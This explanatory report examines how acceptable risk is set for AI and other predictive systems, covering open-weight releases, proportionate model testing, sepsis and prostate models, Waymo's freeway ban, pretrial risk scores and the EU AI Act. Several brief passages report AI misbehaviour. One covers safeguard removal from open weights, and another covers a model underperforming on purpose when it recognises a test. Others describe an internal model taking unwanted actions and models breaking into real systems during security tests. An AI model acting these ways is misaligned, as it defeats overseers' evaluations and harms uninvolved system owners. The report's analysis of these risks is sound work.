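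Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a cyberattack, and the safeguards on the online service stop all but 50 of them. If the developer publishes the weights and attackers remove the safeguards, all 1,000 can use the model's full abilities, which is 20 times as many. This helps explain why the framework recommends lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. A lower threshold doesn't have to mean that less harm is acceptable, because a less capable model can do the same amount of harm when it has less protection around it. A developer might also add a safety margin because it cannot reverse the release.

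The deployment setting of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, changed within weeks. In August 2026, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability had developed faster than it expected. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments before Z.ai published the weights.

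The framework presents this as a good example of a staged release, though Z.ai co-wrote the framework. The delay gave the company and its partners time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public, so the delay did little to limit what a skilled attacker could later do with it.

Other developers can soon match the abilities of a model that is available only through an online service. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. Defenders with early access to a closed model may therefore have only a few months to prepare before similar abilities are available without the same safeguards.

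### Use inside the developer's company

A developer's own staff are few, mostly well trained and easy to contact, which should make internal use safer. However, Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how developers make decisions about internal use. Employees may also give a model access to code and computers that a customer's chatbot would not have.

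In July 2026, OpenAI described its staff's use of a model built to work on its own for long periods. The model had helped disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, the persistence that made it useful also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that limited internal use revealed failures that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control, then restored limited access.

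The case supports starting with a small, closely watched group, since OpenAI could stop the model, which Z.ai cannot do with GLM-5.3. It also shows that passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it works for much longer than the tests last. Internal use can also put outsiders at risk. The Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests did not reach them through any customer, and the systems' owners had not agreed to take part.

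### How much testing a setting deserves

Testing takes time and money, so developers and regulators also have to decide how much of it each setting needs. Suppose the translation model's developer could halve the error rate with a $200,000 round of testing and repairs. In the first year, this would prevent two or three injuries at the furniture company, at about $80,000 per injury prevented, or 500 illnesses at the pharmacy, at $400 per illness prevented. The case for the spending is much stronger at the pharmacy, though someone must still decide whether preventing an injury is worth $80,000.

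A model's risk depends partly on the deployment setting, including how many people will use the model and whether they can download it. Mougan and colleagues proposed in 2026 that the depth of testing should be proportionate to the risk. They apply three requirements from European Union law: a test must be suitable, meaning that it reveals enough about the risk to be useful; necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test would reveal as much; and balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

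Testers would start with a cheap test, such as multiple-choice questions, and continue only if the results were unclear or worrying. For hacking, they might start with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model where the flaws are. If the model did well, they could move on to BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts, and then to CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most to run. They would stop when they were confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues accept that choosing the final balance takes a "scientifically grounded normative judgment", so their method narrows the value judgement but still requires one.

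The main danger is that testers stop too early. A model may fail the easy first test because the testers gave it poor instructions or because it recognised the test and underperformed. The testers would then skip the more expensive test that might have revealed the ability. They could guard against this by giving the full series to a random sample of models that fail the first test.

Open-weight models need different and deeper tests, because testers have to find out what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's criteria for proportionate testing, and most met none.

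The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would base the depth of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that outperform the best closed ones would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while models well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This saves effort on weaker models, but it has the same drawback as using competitors' models as a baseline. As the best closed models improve, a model that needed an outside audit this year could qualify for a simplified evaluation two years later, even if it remained just as capable of breaking into hospital computer systems.

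## How sectors judge the same kind of error differently

Doctors, road regulators and judges all act on predictions that are sometimes wrong, but they tolerate different mistakes. A hospital may accept eight false alarms to find one patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. California took a fleet of driverless cars off its freeways after mistakes that injured nobody. American courts hold about half a million people in jail awaiting trial, although in the highest-risk group of one widely used score, only one person in 40 is rearrested for a violent offence within a month.

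| Sector | What people measure | Acceptance rule | Value judgement inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Cases found, cases missed and false alarms | The benefit to patients outweighs the residual risk | How many needless procedures it is worth doing to find one case |
| Driving | Injury crashes per million miles | The car is at least as safe as a human driver | Which human driver, and whether a good total can excuse a new danger |
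| Criminal justice | Rearrests within a set period | Public safety outweighs the person's liberty | How much time in jail it is worth imposing to prevent one crime |

### Medical devices

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. It makes the manufacturer's top management responsible for the policy on which risks are acceptable. Engineers then estimate each risk, reduce it and estimate it again. If a residual risk fails the company's criteria and further protection isn't practicable, the company may weigh that risk against the device's medical benefits. At the end, it judges all the residual risks together in the same way. The criteria have to reflect regulations, the state of the art and the known concerns of people affected, but ISO does not set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

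The manufacturer therefore estimates the risk, sets the limit, and judges whether the benefits justify exceeding it. A regulator can disagree, but it reviews a case built by the company. The standard counts benefits to a person's health, to patient management and to public health. The saved nursing hours that persuaded the northern health board would probably count if the nurses spent them on other patients, but a smaller wage bill would be hard to include.

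A company can judge a new device by comparing it with an existing one. A data scientist at a device maker told Crabtree and colleagues that new AI products often have no such predecessor, so the manufacturer has to decide what accuracy is acceptable in some other way. Companies therefore have the most freedom to set the standard for the products that people understand least, although regulators may have an opinion on whether they set it fairly.

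### Net benefit

A doctor choosing between diagnostic tests faces a smaller version of the same problem, because one test may find more disease while another causes fewer needless procedures. Decision curve analysis, a method from 2006, puts both on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how to read the results. For *n* patients, the formula is

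net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the doctor's cut-off for acting. As in the clinic example, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, so at a 10% cut-off, nine false alarms cancel out one true positive.

Vickers and colleagues use the example of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. Of these men, 10% have the high-grade kind that benefits from early treatment. A second test detects 40% of those cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it finds 40 of the 100 cancers and sends 90 of the other 900 for a needless biopsy. With a 10% cut-off, its net benefit is

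40 ÷ 1,000 − (90 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 9) = 0.040 − 0.010 = 0.030

This is as good as finding 30 cancers per 1,000 men with no needless biopsies at all. The same sum at other cut-offs gives these results:

| Cut-off | How much worse a miss is than a needless biopsy | Biopsy everyone | Use the second test | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 times | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
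| 20% | 4 times | −0.125 | 0.018 | 0 |

The test makes the same mistakes in every row. It is the best choice for a doctor with a cut-off of 10% or 20%, but a doctor with a cut-off of 5% should biopsy everyone, because the 60 cancers the test misses matter too much. The best choice changes from biopsying everyone to using the test at a cut-off of about 7%.

A decision curve plots a test's net benefit at every risk cut-off, so doctors who disagree about how bad a miss is can each look up their own answer. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it does best across the whole range of reasonable preferences. Doctors then don't have to agree on which preference is right, but someone still has to choose the range. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand more than a 20% risk before acting. For a breast cancer model, *A reproducible open-data framework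 for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* fixed its range in advance at 5% to 30%, which covers people who think a miss is anywhere from 19 times down to 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

The cut-off also depends on evidence. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients a stroke, and a stroke is as bad as a heart attack. The drug is worth taking only for patients whose heart attack risk is above 10%. At that level, it lowers heart attack risk by one percentage point, which equals the stroke risk it adds. If a trial showed that the drug prevents 20% of heart attacks, the cut-off would fall to 5% without anybody's values changing.

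Net benefit can also reveal a fault that the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, misses. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. If a programming error divided every prediction by ten, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUC. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4%, and would probably refuse a biopsy he needed.

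### An AI model for prostate biopsies

Bacchetti, De Nardin and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning Model Integrating Clinical and MRI Features Improves Risk Stratification*, used decision curves to evaluate models on data from 538 men who had had both an MRI scan and a biopsy. The biopsies found significant cancer in 190 of the men. One model used only radiologists' ratings of the scans. Another, a neural network, combined those ratings with clinical data such as age and blood results.

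| | MRI ratings only | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 16 | 25 |
| Needless biopsies | 165 | 130 |

The combined model had a higher AUC than the MRI ratings and would have spared 35 men a needless biopsy, but it missed nine more cancers. It avoided about four biopsies for each extra miss, so it is better only for people who think a missed cancer is less than about four times as bad as a needless biopsy. Those people would choose a biopsy only at a cancer risk somewhere above 20%. In the decision curves, too, the MRI ratings did better up to 20% and the combined model did better above it.

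If Vickers and colleagues are right that nobody should demand more than a 20% risk before a biopsy, the simpler model is better at every reasonable cut-off, even though the paper's title presents the combined model as an improvement. The exact crossing point may differ elsewhere, because all the men in Bacchetti and colleagues' study were white and the models were tested only on men from that same group. Other researchers consider cut-offs above 20%. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* tested another prostate model against a standard rule. At a cut-off of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional cancers. At 30%, it avoided 65 biopsies but missed six additional cancers. The paper suggests that a higher cut-off may suit patients who have other serious illnesses or a limited life expectancy.

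### Why sepsis needs a lower cut-off

A doctor who decides against a prostate biopsy can keep monitoring the patient and do one later. Most of the cancers the combined model missed were among the less aggressive. A needless biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis. These facts support a fairly high cut-off for biopsy.

For sepsis, both considerations favour the opposite approach. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. A false alarm mainly takes a clinician's time and perhaps a blood test. If a hospital considers a missed case 50 times as bad as a false alarm, its cut-off should be a predicted risk of about 2%.

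Dutta and colleagues tested a widely used AI model for predicting sepsis on 198,494 hospital visits, without showing its predictions to staff. At one threshold, the model flagged 82% of sepsis cases but also 19% of the other visits, so staff would have had to assess an average of 8.7 patients to find one case. That is worthwhile if finding a case justifies about eight needless assessments. The same ratio would be too high for a urologist who would do at most four needless biopsies to find one cancer.

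The researchers picked that threshold with a statistical rule that balances the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients correctly cleared. Sepsis occurred in only 3% of visits, so 1% of the cases is 58 patients, while 1% of everyone else is about 1,900. If the rule gives these two groups equal weight, it implies that missing one case is as bad as 33 false alarms. A hospital might well agree with that value judgement, but it should know that the threshold depends on it.

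In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the chosen threshold produced six false alerts for each true one but caught only 62% of cases. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, developers in many studies deliberately accepted more false alarms to catch more cases. A very low threshold can still lead to missed cases if staff start to ignore the alarms.

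Even the number of misses depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under the definition most common in research, but only 2,366 under the one US hospitals use to report quality of care. Net benefit also gives every true positive the same weight, although an alarm is less useful if the doctor already suspects sepsis. When the researchers counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a lactate test, a common early step in investigating sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

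### Driving: safer than whom?

Regulators could require driverless cars to be safer than the average driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers instead to "careful and competent" human drivers. In 2017, a German government ethics commission asked for a positive balance of risk, meaning that automated driving should cause less harm overall than human driving.

These standards can give different answers about the same car. Suppose careful people drive 90% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles, while drunk, tired or reckless people drive the other 10% and have 11 per million. The average is then two per million. An automated car with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles would crash less often than the average but more often than the careful drivers.

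| Standard | Rate to beat, per million miles | Does the car pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | 2.0 | Yes |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | 1.0 | No |
| Positive balance of risk | The rate of the drivers it replaces | Yes, if reckless people would have driven more than 5% of the miles it takes over |

The car adds one injury crash every two million miles if it only replaces careful drivers, but it prevents many if it mostly takes drunk people home from bars. A regulator could measure who uses the cars after approval, but would have to predict this when deciding whether to approve them.

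The average-driver standard allows cars onto the road sooner, which could prevent injuries while engineers improve the cars. But a careful driver who switches to such a car takes on more risk, and pedestrians face a machine that drives worse than most of the people around them. The stricter standard protects both groups but leaves reckless drivers at the wheel for longer. Researchers can estimate the size of each effect, but the regulator has to decide whether protecting careful people from a worse driver justifies more injuries in total.

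### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo's reported record is good enough that some of this disagreement doesn't matter. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. In the invented example, a car with a crash rate 82% below the average would have 0.36 crashes per million miles and easily pass all three tests.

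California nevertheless barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11, 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that a Waymo on another freeway had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles objected to "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

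Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that safety problems had halted its California freeway rides for the second time in 2026. The California restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Its cars may still drive on city streets.

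The department and the company were judging different things. Waymo's figure is an injury rate, which is the measure needed to apply the average-driver standard. A careful and competent driver must also behave properly in each situation, so a car can fail that standard by entering a closed road where people are working, even if it hits no one.

An average over all roads can also hide a problem on one kind of road. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 2.0 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.5 on freeways, while a driverless fleet has 0.3 on city streets and 1.0 on freeways. If 95% of the miles are on city streets, the fleet has about 83% fewer crashes overall even though it is twice as dangerous on freeways. Waymo's actual cars may be safer than human drivers on freeways too. If so, the ban will cause some injuries, because passengers will travel with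 human drivers instead. The department had to choose between that error and the error of waiting until a car hit a road worker.

The 82% figure also covers injuries of all kinds, and few crashes are fatal. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in roughly three deaths over the distance in Waymo's analysis. That is too few to show with any confidence how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on deaths.

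Driverless cars also fail in new ways. Every car in a fleet runs similar software, so a construction zone that causes an error in one car may cause the same error in the next, as happened with three cars in California. A drunk driver's mistake, by contrast, does not make other drivers repeat it. Shared software also allows a single update to correct the whole fleet, which is impossible with human drivers.

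Who is harmed may change as well. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 people, one of them a road worker, and the driverless fleet injures 18, four of them road workers. Injuries fall by 82%, but injuries to road workers quadruple. The fleet would pass under a rule such as GAMAB, which compares only the totals. Under Hansson's criterion, a regulator would have to ask whether the workers, who never chose to take a robotaxi, benefit enough from safer roads elsewhere to make up for the added danger at work. The regulator could avoid the question by requiring the company to make construction zones safe first, roughly as California did.

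### From a risk score to a jail cell

Many judges in the United States consult a computer-generated risk score when deciding whether people awaiting trial may go home. The economist and law professor Megan Stevenson describes how this works in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a podcast episode from the University of Virginia School of Law. The tool combines facts such as a person's criminal record, age and sometimes housing or employment, weighting each by how closely it has tracked later offending, usually measured by rearrest. The total puts the person in a risk category. Low-risk people can go free, moderate-risk people need cash bail or an electronic monitor, and high-risk people should stay in jail.

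Researchers can measure how many people in each risk category are later rearrested. They can't use those rates alone to decide where the boundaries between categories should be, because setting a boundary requires judging how much liberty it is worth taking from people to prevent a crime. *Bail reform*, which surveyed 420 Californians about risk assessment tools, points out that a human decision-maker must ultimately choose the threshold.

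The law gives that person little guidance. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed detention to prevent future crime when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. But Stevenson and her co-author Sandra Mayson know of no statute or court that ties this standard to a numerical probability over a defined period, according to *PRETRIAL DETENTION and the VALUE OF LIBERTY*, a magazine summary of their work.

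### Weighing jail against crime

Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, used a survey to try to find the missing exchange rate between time in jail and being a victim of crime. Respondents first listed what would be hard about each. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and a burglary. If they chose jail, the next question offered a longer stay. After a few such choices, they stated how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime. The survey covered burglary, robbery and serious assault.

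Respondents imagined both harms happening to themselves. Stevenson and Mayson feared that people asked about a stranger in jail would assume he had done something wrong and care less about his suffering. They also avoided asking respondents to price the harms in dollars, because rich people can pay more to avoid the same harm.

| Crime | Time in jail that the median respondent considered equally bad |
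|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day |
| Robbery | 3 days |
| Serious assault | 1 month |

Nearly a third of the sample reported that they or a loved one had been in jail or prison, and another third reported that they or a loved one had been a victim of crime. Stevenson and Mayson write in *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* (The Appeal) that both groups' median answers were almost identical to the overall medians.

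To turn the answers into a cut-off, one must remember that jail harms the person inside whether or not they would have committed a crime. Detention prevents more harm than it causes only if

probability of the crime > harm of the detention ÷ harm of the crime

A month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, so a court can justify detaining someone for a month only if the probability that they would otherwise commit one is 100%. For two weeks' detention, the required probability is about 50%, provided that the assault would happen within those two weeks. To justify a month's detention by preventing lesser crimes, a court would have to expect it to prevent 10 robberies or 30 burglaries.

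No existing tool comes close to identifying such people. In the highest-risk group of one widely used score, 2.5% of people are rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 people from that group for a month to prevent one such offence. If that offence was a serious assault, the harm of jailing them would be 40 times the benefit.

The result depends on counting a detainee's suffering as much as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson argue that the law requires this, since courts may not punish people before conviction. They suspect that in practice officials give it less weight. The same formula shows how much less they would have to give it:

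| Weight of a detainee's suffering compared with a victim's | Cut-off for a month in jail to prevent a serious assault |
|---|---|
| Equal | 100% |
| Half | 50% |
| One tenth | 10% |
| One fortieth | 2.5% |

Judges also have a personal reason to lean towards detention. If they release somebody who then commits a serious crime, the newspapers may report it and the judge may lose their job, but nobody finds out when they jail somebody who would not have committed a crime.

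The cut-off calls for caution, partly because rearrests undercount crimes. If only a quarter of violent offences led to an arrest, the true rate in the highest-risk group would be about 10%, still far below 100%. The survey also left out murder, rape and domestic violence. Stevenson and Mayson explain that asking how long people would stay in jail to avoid being murdered makes no sense, since most would accept a lifetime.

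This omission matters more than the undercounting. Suppose one in 100 of the violent offences that detention prevents is a murder, a murder is as bad as 50 years in jail, and the rest are serious assaults. The average offence is then as bad as about seven months in jail, and the cut-off for a month's detention falls from 100% to about 14%. If one in 20 is a murder, the cut-off falls to about 3%, close to the rate in the highest-risk group. The case against detaining that group is therefore strong if detention prevents only ordinary assaults, but otherwise it depends on how often the worst crimes occur and how bad people consider them.

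*Choosing Freedom*, which Stevenson and Mayson wrote with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth for Inquest, acknowledges that the method leaves out harm to families and communities, and that people may imagine jail or crime inaccurately. Bambauer and Roth used a similar survey and found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack instead of going to prison, but Stevenson and Mayson found no such difference.

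The survey also cannot establish whether a court should have to follow the median answer. Some people would reject the whole calculation because they believe the state must never jail a responsible adult for a crime that has not happened.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

A risk score can also treat groups of people differently, and there are at least two reasonable ways to test for this. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of reoffending in every group, so that half of the people with a 50% score reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Error rates are equal if the tool wrongly flags the same share of people who don't reoffend in each group and misses the same share of those who do. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool generally cannot pass both tests. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version of this in 2016, and so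 did Alexandra Chouldechova.

Suppose a tool gives everyone either a high score, meaning a 50% chance of reoffending, or a low one, meaning 10%. Both scores are accurate in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The reoffending rate is 30% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500 people, of whom 250 reoffend | 250 people, of whom 125 reoffend |
| Low scores | 500 people, of whom 50 reoffend | 750 people, of whom 75 reoffend |
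| Harmless people with a high score | 250 of 700 (36%) | 125 of 800 (16%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 50 of 300 (17%) | 75 of 200 (38%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high score in group A as in group B. A court could equalise that rate by detaining only about 219 of the 500 high scorers in group A. But it would then release the other 281, who have a 50% risk of reoffending, while detaining everyone in group B with the same risk. The share of reoffenders released would still be unequal, at 64% in group A and 38% in group B.

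This isn't a defect of the invented numbers. Call the share of a group that reoffends *b*, the share of flagged people who reoffend *v*, and the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses *m*. The tool correctly flags *b*(1 − *m*) of the group. For each of these people, it wrongly flags (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* others. Dividing by the harmless share of the group, 1 − *b*, gives

share of harmless people flagged = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × (1 − *m*)

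If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the left-hand side must also differ. The exceptions, such as a tool that never makes a mistake, are of little practical use.

The conflict became public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in a Florida county. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. The two sides were using different tests, and more data could not have shown which test was right.

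Supporters of calibration argue that a judge should treat people with the same risk alike, while supporters of equal error rates argue that harmless people should face the same chance of losing their liberty, whatever their group. Better evidence can still affect the choice. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents may be arrested more often without committing more crimes. A score that predicts arrests equally well for everyone would then overstate the danger those residents pose, which weakens the case for relying on its calibration.

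The same arithmetic applies in hospitals, where it causes less concern. Dutta and colleagues recorded sepsis in 3.3% of white patients' visits and 2.1% of Black patients' visits, so a sepsis alarm that was equally well calibrated for both groups would generally have unequal error rates. A false sepsis alarm leads to an unneeded examination, so a hospital would probably worry more about whose sepsis it misses. A court would probably worry more about whom it jails needlessly, because a false alarm there can keep someone in jail for a month.

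A higher cut-off for detention would also shrink the problem. With the survey's cut-off of 100% for a month in jail, a court would detain nobody in either group, since even the high scorers have only a 50% risk. The conflict would remain for milder measures with lower cut-offs, such as electronic monitoring, where a mistake does less harm.

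## How the answer changes between jurisdictions

Hospitals and courts often choose their own cut-offs because nobody has set one for them. Legislators can make such choices for everyone in advance by banning a use, sorting systems into classes with different duties, or defining which harms count, or they can leave the limit to the company. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, does all four in different provisions. American, British and Chinese rules rely more heavily on one or two of these approaches.

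### What the EU forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices. For example, companies may not use AI to harmfully manipulate people without their knowledge, assign them social scores, or build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. Police may use live face recognition in public only in narrow cases, such as a terrorist threat or a search for a missing person. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

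Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes these bans as precautionary, meaning that legislators thought the possible harm was too grave to wait for proof. A ban makes most risk estimation unnecessary because an assessor only has to establish whether a system fits the legal description. An employer can't escape the rule by showing that the software does little harm in its own offices.

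Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes two main objections to emotion recognition at work. The first is that software may not reliably read emotions from a face or voice, partly because people express them differently in different cultures. This objection is factual, and better software could resolve it. The second objection is that employees can hardly refuse their employer. Better software would make this problem worse, because the employer would then know who was bored or angry.

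The exceptions reintroduce some weighing of harms and benefits. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a construction company might be allowed to measure workers' stress to prevent fatal accidents if no less intrusive method would work. An office may not conduct general stress monitoring, even for a wellness programme. The ban does not cover software that detects only fatigue, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

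The ban also protects workers but not customers. Article 5 bars a call centre from analysing an operator's anger, but not a caller's. This difference makes sense only if the operator's dependence on the employer matters, since doubts about accuracy apply to both people.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added these bans in July. They cover systems made for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards.

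Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Even a ban therefore contains an acceptance criterion when it applies to a general image generator. The preamble gives no figure, so a regulator must decide whether, for example, one prohibited image in every million attempts is rare enough.

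The older bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a year after they took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, companies may sell high-risk systems if they meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and risk management. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or because it is such a product itself, as many medical devices are. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, grading exams, credit scoring, policing, asylum decisions or running critical infrastructure.

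Legislators made one judgement about each whole category, so software that filters CVs for a company with 20 applicants a year is in the same class as software that filters millions. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification in February 2026. According to the law firm Arendt, it was still consulting on drafts in July.

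The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved the date for the Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the clinic software counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the 2028 date applies. Legislators postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready and complying without them would have cost companies much more, not because anyone had found the systems to be safer.

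The Omnibus also lets a provider keep selling a high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Suppose two companies sell hiring software with the same error rate, one starting on December 1, 2027 and the other on December 3. Only the second has to comply, although the risk to applicants is identical. The first company also has a reason not to improve its product much, because a significant redesign would end the exemption. Legislators accepted this to give companies certainty about products they had already launched.

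In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU has gained time without fixing this.

### Who judges what is acceptable?

Providers of high-risk systems will have to identify, estimate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. This duty covers risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only those the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's official text, requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

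The article does not specify who makes the judgement or set a limit. In practice, providers will usually decide, because they assess most high-risk systems themselves. They must also test each system against "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that are appropriate to its purpose. One maker of hiring software could let its product wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants, and another could allow 10%. A regulator who thought 10% was too high would have to argue that the threshold was inappropriate. Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias and loss of privacy.

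The Commission's first draft, from 2021, was stricter and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued while the EU was still negotiating the law that this wording was unworkable, because a developer can nearly always add one more safeguard and so never knows when to stop.

Their evidence came from medical devices. In 2010, the European Commission objected to a version of the standard ISO 14971 that let manufacturers consider costs. The European edition then required manufacturers to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". Certification bodies reported that nobody was sure how far risks had to be reduced, and some consultants advised companies to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Companies were still weighing costs against safety, but outsiders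 could no longer check how they did it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, borrowed from negligence law. A court considers how likely and how severe a harm was, what a precaution would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless. They suggested ALARP as a possible compromise because it gives safety more weight than cost.

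Fraser and Bello y Villarino also raised a serious objection to their own proposal. AI companies gain from deciding that a safeguard is too expensive, and their engineers have no public mandate to weigh other people's rights. They answered that "as far as possible" does not avoid this problem. Companies would look to the "state of the art" to learn when to stop, which could mean copying whatever large technology companies do. In early 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. Companies would also look to technical standards, but the committees that write them have little experience with human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore wanted regulators and the people affected to help decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision the Commission itself had described in 2000 as "an eminently political responsibility".

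The final text adopted only part of what they wanted:

| | Commission's draft (2021) | Parliament's draft (2023) | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to reduce risks by design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| Residual risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Outside experts and affected groups | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned |
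| Weighing safeguards against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

The final article does use "reasonably" elsewhere, to limit which risks a provider has to consider. Legal scholars disagree about whether the article as a whole allows providers to weigh costs. Teichmann reads it as a form of ALARP, but the text does not mention gross disproportion.

The choice of reading can decide whether a company has to add a safeguard. Suppose the maker of the clinic software could add a second AI model that rechecks every message and prevents two deaths a year. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $20 million a year.

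| Yearly cost of the second model | Cost-benefit test | ALARP | Literal reading of "technically feasible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Required | Required | Required |
| $30 million | Not required | Probably required | Required |
| $400 million | Not required | Not required | Required |

The literal reading again leaves it unclear when to stop, since spending $400 million is technically feasible. If a company withdrew the software to avoid the cost, patients would lose its benefits.

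Standards could settle the matter, because a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. So no harmonised standard yet specifies when a residual risk is acceptable under Article 9.

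### The EU's Code of Practice

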